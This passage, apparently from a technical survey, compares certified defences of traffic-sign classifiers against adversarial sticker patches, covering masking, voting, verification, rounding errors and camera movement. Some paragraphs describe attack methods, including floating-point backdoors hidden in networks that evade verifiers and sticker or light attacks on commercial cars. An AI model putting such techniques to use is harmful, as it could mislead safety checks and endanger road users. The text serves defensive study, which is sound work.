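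Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so a lead of more than 2 × 49 = 98 is always enough. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the standard condition for voting defences. With 400 votes for stop and 310 for yield, the lead is only 90 and the condition fails, because changing 49 votes could make the result 351 to 359.

The standard condition assumes that all 49 votes within the patch's reach were for stop. Metzen and Yatsura count the actual votes instead. If the 49 windows at one position include 20 votes for stop, 15 for yield and 14 for other classes, the worst patch there takes 20 votes from stop and gives yield another 34. Stop still wins by 380 to 344, so a patch at this position cannot change the prediction. Checking every position this way typically raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points.

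The size of each vote must also be limited. Many networks average their local scores, so a patch could make one score large enough to outweigh all the others. Metzen and Yatsura turn every local score into 0 or 1. *PatchGuard* (2020) instead masks suspicious local features before combining the rest.

Voting can be fast, because one pass through a suitable network produces all the local votes. Metzen and Yatsura certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor. But voting lowers accuracy on clean images, because each vote is based on only part of the image. A small window on a stop sign, for example, may contain nothing but red paint. On ImageNet, PatchGuard classified only 54.6% of clean images correctly, compared with more than 80% for standard networks.

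### Covering the patch with masks

PatchCleanser keeps the standard network and masks parts of the image before classifying it. The defender does not know where the patch is, so at least one mask must cover it completely wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, masks of width p + s − 1 guarantee this. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, six masks of width 64 are enough in each direction, so 36 masks cover all 37,249 possible patch positions.

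The system classifies an image in three steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 masked copies. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every second mask to it in turn. If all the answers for one such first mask agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer from step 1.

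Xiang and colleagues proved a simple condition under which no patch can change the result. Suppose that the network classifies the clean image as "stop" under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. An attacker then adds a patch, and some mask M covers it. With M in place, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, because M hides the only pixels that differ. It follows that:

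- M on its own gives "stop"
- any first mask followed by M gives "stop"
- M followed by any second mask gives "stop".

Step 1 cannot return a wrong class, because the answers can agree only if they all match the answer under M, which is "stop". Step 2 cannot either, because the second round always includes M, so a unanimous answer must be "stop". Step 3 could return a wrong class only if the majority answer were wrong. But then the answer under M would have differed from the majority, so step 2 would have tested M, found that every second mask gave "stop", and returned "stop" before step 3.

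To certify an image, the defender only has to classify copies of it masked with each pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting a mask paired with itself. These 666 predictions determine whether the image is certified, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed, without computing bounds on any neuron. The proof uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works for any classifier. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy.

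The guarantee depends on the assumed patch size, and a larger patch may not be fully covered by any mask. It also requires the network to recognize the object with two masks over the image, each larger than the patch. This is a serious restriction for signs that differ in a single digit. If a mask hides the 5 on a speed-limit sign, the image no longer shows which limit applies, and certification fails even if no patch of the permitted size could change the 5 into another digit.

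### Accuracy and speed

Masking is slow because the system has to classify many copies of each image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by combining masks with small receptive fields. It runs the first layers once on the whole image. These layers have small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of their output. It then applies the masks to this output and repeats only the remaining layers. Applying the masks deeper in the network leaves fewer layers to repeat.

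The table shows their ImageNet results for a 2% patch, with all speeds measured on the same graphics processor.

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, divided halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
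| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its original tests because the network used in those tests had extra training data. The fastest version of PatchCURE loses almost no speed and certifies far more images than PatchGuard. But gaining the last 17 percentage points of certified accuracy makes the system about 95 times slower.

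These speeds are for clean images, where the classifier usually gives all the masked copies the same label. A patch that makes the labels differ triggers PatchCleanser's second round, so the system is slowest under attack, and a car would have to allow for that delay.

Results also vary with the kind of image. The version divided halfway certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images but only 33.8% of house numbers, although it classified 95.7% of clean house numbers correctly. One likely reason is that a mask can hide the digit to be classified and leave its neighbours in view.

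### Warnings instead of answers

Certified detection needs only one round of masks. Suppose the network classifies a clean stop sign as "stop" under each mask. If a patch changes the network's output to "yield", the output is still "stop" when a mask covers the patch, so the system detects the disagreement and raises a warning. It cannot determine which answer is right, since the attacker may control all the other masked copies.

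*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that this simple test certified 74.3% of German traffic signs against a 2% patch. The unprotected network classified 97.5% correctly. Many of the uncertified signs failed because at least one mask made the network misclassify them even without an attack.

Zhou and colleagues' method, HiCert, can certify some of these signs. It allows a wrong answer under a mask if the network's confidence in that answer is below a threshold, such as 0.8. In return, the system must warn whenever a masked answer differs from the unmasked one or has confidence below the threshold. When a patch on a certified image makes the network output a wrong class, one of the masks covers the patch, so the network gives the same answer under that mask as it would for the clean image. If this answer differs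 from the unmasked output, the system warns. If it matches, it is also wrong, and certification has already established that wrong answers under a mask have low confidence, so the system still warns.

HiCert certified 91.7% of the traffic signs at a threshold of 0.8, but it also gave many more false warnings. On ImageNet, the share of correctly classified clean images that triggered a warning rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. The shares for traffic signs can be calculated from other figures in the same comparison, because HiCert warns about a correctly classified sign unless every prediction on its masked versions is correct and confident.

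| Method | Traffic signs certified | Correctly classified clean signs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | 74.3% | 24% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 29% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 91.7% | 45% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 96.6% | 59% |

A system that warned about every image would fully satisfy the definition of certified detection but be useless, so the certified share means little without the rate of false warnings. HiCert may suit a checkpoint where staff can inspect every flagged item. A car that receives false warnings for nearly half of the signs it classifies correctly needs another source for the speed limit. An attacker may also want only to cause warnings, which anyone can do with a sticker.

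Zhou and colleagues also attacked the signs that one-mask agreement could not certify. With a 32-pixel patch, they evaded the detector on just over a quarter of these signs. The rest withstood this particular attack, though they had no guarantee. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on almost every uncertified image.

### Recovering the answer in one round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover the right class without a second round of masking. The masks are arranged so that k of them cover each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the classifier gives the same answer for every masked image, the system returns that answer. If the answers differ and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

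With the same type of network and a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, they report 96.4%, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

These figures may not measure the same guarantee. CertMask's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover a patch, and none of them proves that the rule for choosing the answer is correct under attack. Suppose six masks cover the patch on a stop sign and a seventh hides nearly all of it. The classifier may then answer "stop" for those seven masked copies and "yield" for the rest. No class appears exactly six times, so the system returns the majority answer, "yield". PatchCleanser's second round rules out this failure. Without a further condition to exclude it, CertMask guarantees only that an attack will cause disagreement among the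 copies, which is enough to detect the attack but not to recover the correct answer. The 75.5% is close to the 74.6% that ViP, an earlier detection method, achieved on ImageNet with the same patch size.

The gain in speed is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues say that CertMask's computing time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks. By the paper's formula, the 2% test takes 42 × 28 = 1,176. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser classifies 36 masked copies of the image when the predictions all agree and at most 1,296 when they do not.

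### Photographs that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser certifies clean test images with known labels. In use, it receives unlabeled photographs, some of which may already contain a patch. Using the network's own answer in place of the true label does not help. If a patch makes the network classify a stop sign as "yield", the mask that covers the patch restores the answer "stop", so the masked copies cannot all agree with the network. This check therefore cannot certify any image produced by a successful attack on a certified image.

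*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a masking method that can certify such photographs. The method relies on the clean original differing from the attacked photograph in only one patch. If the system gives the same answer for every image that differs from the attacked photograph in one patch, it must also give that answer for the clean original.

Proving this requires considering images with two patches, the attacker's and a hypothetical second one elsewhere. Covering them may take two masks, and checking the result takes two more, so MRCert uses up to four. It keeps the network's original answer if no pair of masks changes it. Otherwise, it looks for one mask under which the network's answer stays the same when any two more are added. If there is none, it looks for a pair of masks that passes the same test. For an attacked photograph, the certificate requires one mask under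 which the answer stays the same when any three more are added.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs and looked at those that the unprotected network then misclassified. The table shows how many of these each system classified correctly with a certificate, and how many clean test images it certified.

| Patch | MRCert, attacked | PatchCURE, attacked | MRCert, clean | PatchCURE, clean |
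|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 35.1% | 0% | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| 32 × 32 | 24.8% | 0% | 39.5% | 53.4% |

PatchCURE scores zero because, by the argument above, it could not certify any photograph that had fooled the unprotected network. This does not mean that it misclassified the attacked images. Over all 500 patched photographs, it returned the right class more often than MRCert, with 67.6% against 62.4% for the smaller patch and 62.2% against 49.0% for the larger one.

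This test used specific attacks, but Zhou and colleagues also proved a guarantee for all attacks. If no combination of four masks changes the answer for a clean image, MRCert will recover and certify every version of that image with one patch. This condition held for 38.7% of ImageNet images with the smaller patch and 15.6% with the larger one.

The certificate shows that the system would give the same answer without the patch. If the system misclassifies the clean sign, MRCert can certify that mistake. The certificate is invalid if the photograph contains two patches or one that is larger than assumed.

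### Exact verification of covered pixels

Another line of work does not modify the classifier and tries to determine exactly whether covering part of an image can change the predicted class. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) expressed this covering as extra layers in front of the network. They then passed the longer network to a solver that either proves the class stays the same or returns a counterexample. They also proved that this verification problem is NP-complete.

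In *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) considered an attacker who changes up to five pixels anywhere in the image. A 28 × 28 digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check separately. But a proof that any change to a larger set of pixels is harmless also covers every smaller set inside it. Their program, Calzone, chooses larger sets that together contain every group of five, and divides a set if its proof fails. It usually finished within minutes, though the hardest cases took hours. Its 2024 successor, CoVerD, reduced the average time by a factor of up to 5.1.

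Attacks on scattered pixels differ from patch attacks. Five scattered pixels can be anywhere in the image, while the pixels in a patch are adjacent, and even a 3 × 3 patch contains nine. But covering many small sets of pixels with a few large ones also works for patches, and preimage approximation could use this idea.

### Five differences from preimage approximation

| | Preimage approximation | Training with interval bounds | Votes and masks | Exact verification |
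|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | one per run | any, checked one by one | any | any, for the changes considered |
| Classifier | unaltered | retrained | new network or new way of choosing the answer | unaltered |
| Scale | 32 × 32 colour images, small networks | small images and networks | 224 × 224 images, large networks | small images and networks |
| Result | set of safe contents and an estimated share | proof or no proof | proof or no proof | proof or counterexample |
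| Main cost | minutes per image and position, beforehand | long training | extra work or lower accuracy at run time | minutes to hours, beforehand |

Proofs for fixed patch positions could be combined to cover a smaller patch anywhere on the image. A 3 × 3 patch has 900 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image, and 64 well-placed 6 × 6 patches contain them all. If PREMAP2 proved all 64 safe for every combination of pixel values, the unaltered network would withstand a 3 × 3 patch anywhere. At ten minutes each, the runs would take almost 11 hours for one image. They would also have to cover each region completely, whereas the published tests stopped at 90% of the preimage. The proof would fail if even one combination of pixel values in a single 6 × 6 patch were harmful, even if every 3 × 3 patch was safe.

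According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which is less than three seconds per image for all patch positions. In use, PatchCleanser must also run the classifier dozens of times on every new photograph. Preimage approximation does all its computation beforehand, so it doesn't slow the classifier down.

With masking, an image counts as uncertified if one pair of masks changes the answer, and the defender does not learn which patch contents are dangerous or how common they are. PREMAP2 can still return a set of provably safe contents for such an image. However, its completion rates are not comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because a completed case covers only one patch position and harmful contents may remain there, while an image certified by PatchCleanser has none at any position.

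### Whether patches were intractable before

Björklund and colleagues describe certification against patch attacks as intractable for existing methods, but this is wrong for patch defences in general. Four years earlier, PatchCleanser had certified most of the ImageNet test images against patches with 3,072 free values. The largest patches in the PREMAP2 tests have 108.

PatchCleanser achieved this by changing how the system reaches its answer, so that one masked copy of the image that hides the patch is enough to protect the result. It never works out what the network does with a patch in view, which is the problem PREMAP2 tries to solve. Without the masks, the same network has no guarantee, so PatchCURE's comparison lists it at 0%.

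The claim of intractability is more reasonable for an unaltered network and every possible patch content, because exact preimage methods are infeasible in that setting and ProbSpec completed few of the hard traffic-sign cases. But "intractable" is too strong for easy cases, such as the 3 × 3 patch on a handwritten digit that PREMAP handled without splitting. Yes-or-no verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can also take the same patch region as input.

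Masking gives a stronger guarantee to someone who controls the whole recognition system and can run the extra passes. Preimage approximation is for cases where the classifier has to stay as it is, for example because a supplier has fixed its design or the car's computer can't run 36 passes per image in time. It also suits an engineer who wants to know which patch contents a particular network can withstand.

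## From a certified image to a sign on the road

A PREMAP2 certificate covers one photograph, one patch position and one network, and it assumes that the network calculates without rounding errors. On the road, a sticker can be anywhere on the sign. The car's network may be much larger and does round its results, and the camera takes many pictures a second.

### Every position of the patch

A 4 × 4 patch has 29 × 29 = 841 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image. Björklund and colleagues report an average of 204 seconds per under-approximation for the convolutional traffic-sign network. At that speed, checking every position on one image would take about 48 hours on one graphics processor, and a thousand images would take more than five years.

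This is a rough estimate. The average mixes patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, and the program stopped any run that had not reached its target within ten minutes. That happened in 30% of cases, so at the same rate about 250 of the 841 positions would still be unfinished after the 48 hours. If every position took the full ten minutes, the total would be 140 hours. The runs are independent, so 100 processors could do 48 hours of work in about half an hour. Masking defences cover all positions in seconds, but they change how the system reaches its answer.

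A grid of non-overlapping 4 × 4 squares, as in the maps of important sign areas, includes only 64 patch positions, or 8% of all possible positions. Proofs for all 64 squares would not cover a sticker that overlaps two of them.

Using larger patches would reduce the number of runs, since 100 well-placed 6 × 6 patches contain all 841 positions of a 4 × 4 sticker. This would be enough only if each proof covered every possible content of the larger patch. A 4 × 4 sticker leaves 60 of the larger patch's 108 values unchanged, so the sticker's possible contents have zero volume within the larger patch's input region. An under-approximation that fills 90% of that region could miss all of them.

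Real stickers also don't line up with the pixel grid, so a sticker four pixels wide usually touches five columns. Proofs for all 841 positions would therefore cover upright square stickers only up to three pixels wide. If a 60-centimetre sign is 24 pixels across, three pixels is 7.5 centimetres. Any blur from the lens or from resizing the image reduces that width further.

### Larger networks

A patch can affect a larger share of the neurons in deeper layers. In the convolutional traffic-sign network, which has 33,664 ReLU neurons, a 6 × 6 patch can change up to 7% of the neurons in the first ReLU layer, 44% in the second and all of them in the third.

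A neuron is more likely to be unstable when more of its inputs can vary. A 3 × 3 patch fills only one of the first layer's windows, while a 6 × 6 patch fills 16. A larger patch therefore affects more neurons and gives many of them a wider range. Relaxation errors widen the ranges further in later layers.

The next table compares the largest patch in the PREMAP2 tests with the usual patch for testing masking defences on ImageNet. It assumes that the first layer has 3 × 3 windows and 32 neurons at each position for both images.

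| | 6 × 6 patch on a 32 × 32 image | 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Free values | 108 | 3,072 |
| First-layer neurons | 28,800 | 1,577,088 |
| First-layer neurons the patch can change | 2,048 | 36,992 |
| Inequalities in the output condition | 42 | 999 |

On the larger image, the patch can change more neurons in the first layer alone than the whole traffic-sign network contains. By the cube rule for hit-and-run sampling, each sample would also take about 23,000 times as many steps.

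Björklund and colleagues leave larger convolutional networks and transformers to future work. An image transformer divides the picture into tiles, and each layer combines information from all of them, so even a small patch can affect the whole network from the first layer onwards.

Transformers also multiply values that both depend on the image, and these products need linear bounds of their own. If a is at least l and b is at least m, then (a − l)(b − m) ≥ 0, which gives

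ab ≥ ma + lb − lm.

When a and b both range from −1 to 1, this bound is −1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting the ranges reduces the error, but the product is still curved in every subregion. PREMAP's completeness result relies on each ReLU becoming exactly linear after one split, so it would not carry over to transformers.

Small images were still common in verification research in 2026. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, tested a network that detects whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. They reduced every image to 32 × 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle the network, according to the paper's supplement. Relaxation methods have handled much larger networks when the input had only a few parameters, such as the strength of a blur, but a patch has at least 27 parameters.

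Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that recent work applies another kind of certification to models with billions of parameters. This method computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the image changes. If the margin is larger than L times a distance ε, every image within ε of the original gets the same class.

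However, a patch is a very large change by this measure, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The standard distance for CIFAR-10 images in Murray's tests is 0.141. The largest change a 3 × 3 colour patch can make is between 2.6 and 5.2, depending on the pixels it covers, so the margin would have to be at least 18 times as large as the standard test requires.

### Rounding errors

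The proofs behind PREMAP treat every weight, pixel and score as an exact real number. Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the sum gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order of operations, which varies between processors and software libraries, can therefore change a network's scores.

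Rounding matters most when the margin is close to zero. If an image's exact margin is 0.0000001, the proof is correct, but the computer may calculate a negative margin and output another class.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such images in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until an exact verifier could only just prove that small pixel changes would not alter its class.
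2. They used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a mistake.
3. They made tiny random adjustments, initially of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until the computed class changed.

They tried this with 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images, using five ways of computing a convolution, and found an image that contradicted the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. The results depended strongly on the software. With a fast method that had larger rounding errors, they found a contradiction for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images, compared with six for another method on the same graphics processor.

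CROWN was less exposed to rounding errors because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened versions. PREMAP has a similar safety buffer at first, but splitting gradually removes it. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the lower bounds equal the true margins, and images on the edge of the certified set have a smallest margin of exactly zero. A more precise approximation therefore includes more images that rounding could affect.

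A user can restore some buffer through the constants d_j in the output condition, for example by requiring "stop" to lead by at least 0.001. Jia and Rinard warn that this buffer is not a guarantee unless someone also proves that the rounding errors are smaller than it.

The danger seems small for normally trained networks. Murray used three image networks to test a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. When the allowed change to an image was of the usual size, a search found no certified test image whose guarantee failed on the real network. Failures appeared only when the allowed change was at most about two millionths.

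A supplier who chooses the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit network and cancelled its effect in the next layer. This hardly changes the network in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, cancelling such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. But for 24 of the 9,549 certified images, the search found an image within the allowed distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced false certificates for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

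Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in neural networks that depend on how a computer performs its calculations. Their digit network normally classified 98.11% of images correctly, but only 0.11% when the backdoor was active. On a graphics processor, one backdoor was active when the network processed images one at a time but not in batches of ten.

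Szász and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on four such networks, and none detected every backdoor. β-CROWN, which PREMAP2 uses to compute its bounds, missed three of the four. This is a serious problem for a car manufacturer that receives a finished network from a supplier it does not trust, because a valid proof about the weights may not hold for what the car computes.

Murray bounds the rounding error separately. The certifier calculates how far the floating-point scores could differ from the exact ones anywhere in the region, and certifies an image only if its margin is large enough that this difference could not change the predicted class. It also accounts for rounding in its own calculations. The check takes milliseconds, and its guarantee applies to fully connected networks whose arithmetic follows standard rounding rules. PREMAP could include a similar allowance in d_j,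 but someone would first have to derive it for patch regions and account for errors in the polytopes' coefficients.

Another solution, suggested by Jia and Rinard, is to round all values inside the network to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is large enough, different processors produce identical results, and the verifier can model them exactly. The proof then applies to the rounded network, which may classify signs less accurately.

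### From the street to a cropped sign

A car's camera photographs the whole street, and the recognition system usually finds the sign, crops it and resizes the crop before classifying it. PREMAP2's certificate covers only the classification of the resized crop. If a sticker makes the system miss the sign, the classifier never receives an image of it, so the certificate doesn't apply.

A sticker can also shift the crop, and a one-pixel shift changes values across the picture, including many that the certificate assumes are fixed. Masking defences have the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues assume that every image in use is either a clean sample or a clean sample with a patch, which excludes images with a shifted crop.

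Distance also changes the image. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 60-centimetre sign is 12 pixels wide at 50 metres, 24 at 25 metres and 60 at 10 metres. Resizing every crop to 32 × 32 pixels makes the signs the same size, but the distant sign still has less detail, and the edge of a sticker falls across different pixels.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers the 40 metres between the first and last of these distances in about 2.9 seconds. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 86 photographs. For a sticker at one known place on the sign, PREMAP2 could process all 86 in about five hours at its average speed. The certificates would apply only to those photographs, and the next drive would produce different photographs.

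Exposure is easier to include. If the camera brightens the whole picture by a factor of 1 + e, each uncovered pixel changes from x_i to (1 + e)x_i. The covered pixels can already take any value, so exposure adds only one input, e, to the 27 values of a 3 × 3 patch. A few extra ReLUs can cut off values above 1. This method handles a uniform change in brightness, but not a camera that adjusts dark and bright areas differently.

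### Certifying camera movement

Durand and colleagues certify a network for a range of camera positions and angles. When a camera moves around a flat surface such as a traffic sign, a formula called a homography maps each pixel in the new view to the point in the original photograph where its value comes from.

If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in column u takes its value from column

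u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c is the central column. For the central column itself, this simplifies to x_c + f tan ψ. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 5° moves the source by almost nine pixels.

As ψ changes, a pixel may go from the black edge of a letter to white paint and then to grey. Durand and colleagues bound its value with straight lines:

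1. They compute the pixel's value at several angles and fit lines below and above these samples.
2. They calculate how fast the value can change with the angle, which limits how far it could cross a line between two samples.
3. If this limit is too loose, they divide the range of angles and repeat the calculation.
4. They move each line by the largest possible violation, so that the pixel's value provably stays between the lines.

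A verifier then checks the network for all images within these bounds. The method extends *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which covered simpler changes such as rotating a flat picture. The earlier method resolved up to 32% more verification cases than existing methods on digits and CIFAR-10 images.

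Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections. The table shows the percentage they certified for one network per collection.

| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting sideways, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Tilting up or down, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turning left or right, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moving forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
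| Moving sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moving vertically, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The traffic-sign result comes from one small benchmark network that is also fragile under simple pixel changes. The verifier timed out in 178 cases, so some of the zeros come from unfinished proofs. Durand and colleagues tried filling the empty edges of the turned images with reflected scenery instead of black, but this did not change the traffic-sign results.

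The results for moving the camera are also limited to surfaces lying flat on the ground, such as a runway or a road marking, because the formulas in the supplement describe that case. An upright sign facing an approaching car simply becomes larger in the image. The general homography covers this case, but the table has no figures for it.

Small movements are much easier to certify. The share of digit images certified against camera rotation fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. The runway network did worse, with 16% of images certified for movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. Durand and colleagues had not trained it to withstand camera movement.

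These tests involve no patch. A patch could be added by dividing the camera's range of movement into small steps. For each step, every pixel that the sticker could touch would vary from 0 to 1, and every other pixel would vary between its lowest and highest values during that step. This is a box, so PREMAP2 could take it as an input region. But almost all 3,072 values would vary, and the box would not capture how they change together. Neither Durand and colleagues nor Björklund and colleagues tested this combination.

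### Attacks on commercial cars

Attacks that fool a network in the laboratory often fail on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes the first large-scale measurement of physical-world attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than expected. Some worked every time against certain functions but did not carry over to other systems.

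One likely reason is that the cars keep a recognized sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker has to hide a stop sign throughout the approach, because a single correct recognition is enough to store it. If a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it hides the sign in all of 20 frames is only 12%. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real chance could be much higher, but the success rate per frame still overstates how often the attack works.

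Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the system in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one false reading in 20 frames is 88%. The car may then keep the fake sign in memory until it has driven past.

The low success rate does not show that these cars are robust, because the attacks came from earlier research and an attacker could design new ones for a particular car. Cao and colleagues tested attacks with light by running recognition networks on altered images, not on moving cars. If a car's system remembers signs, an attacker would have to keep the beam on for the whole approach to hide a sign, but a brief flash might be enough to create a false one.

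The number of frames a certificate must cover depends on whether the attack hides the sign or causes a false reading. If a car remembers a sign after one reading, a proof that a single frame always gives "stop" could defeat a hiding attack, provided the detector finds the sign. To rule out a false reading, the proof has to hold for every frame.
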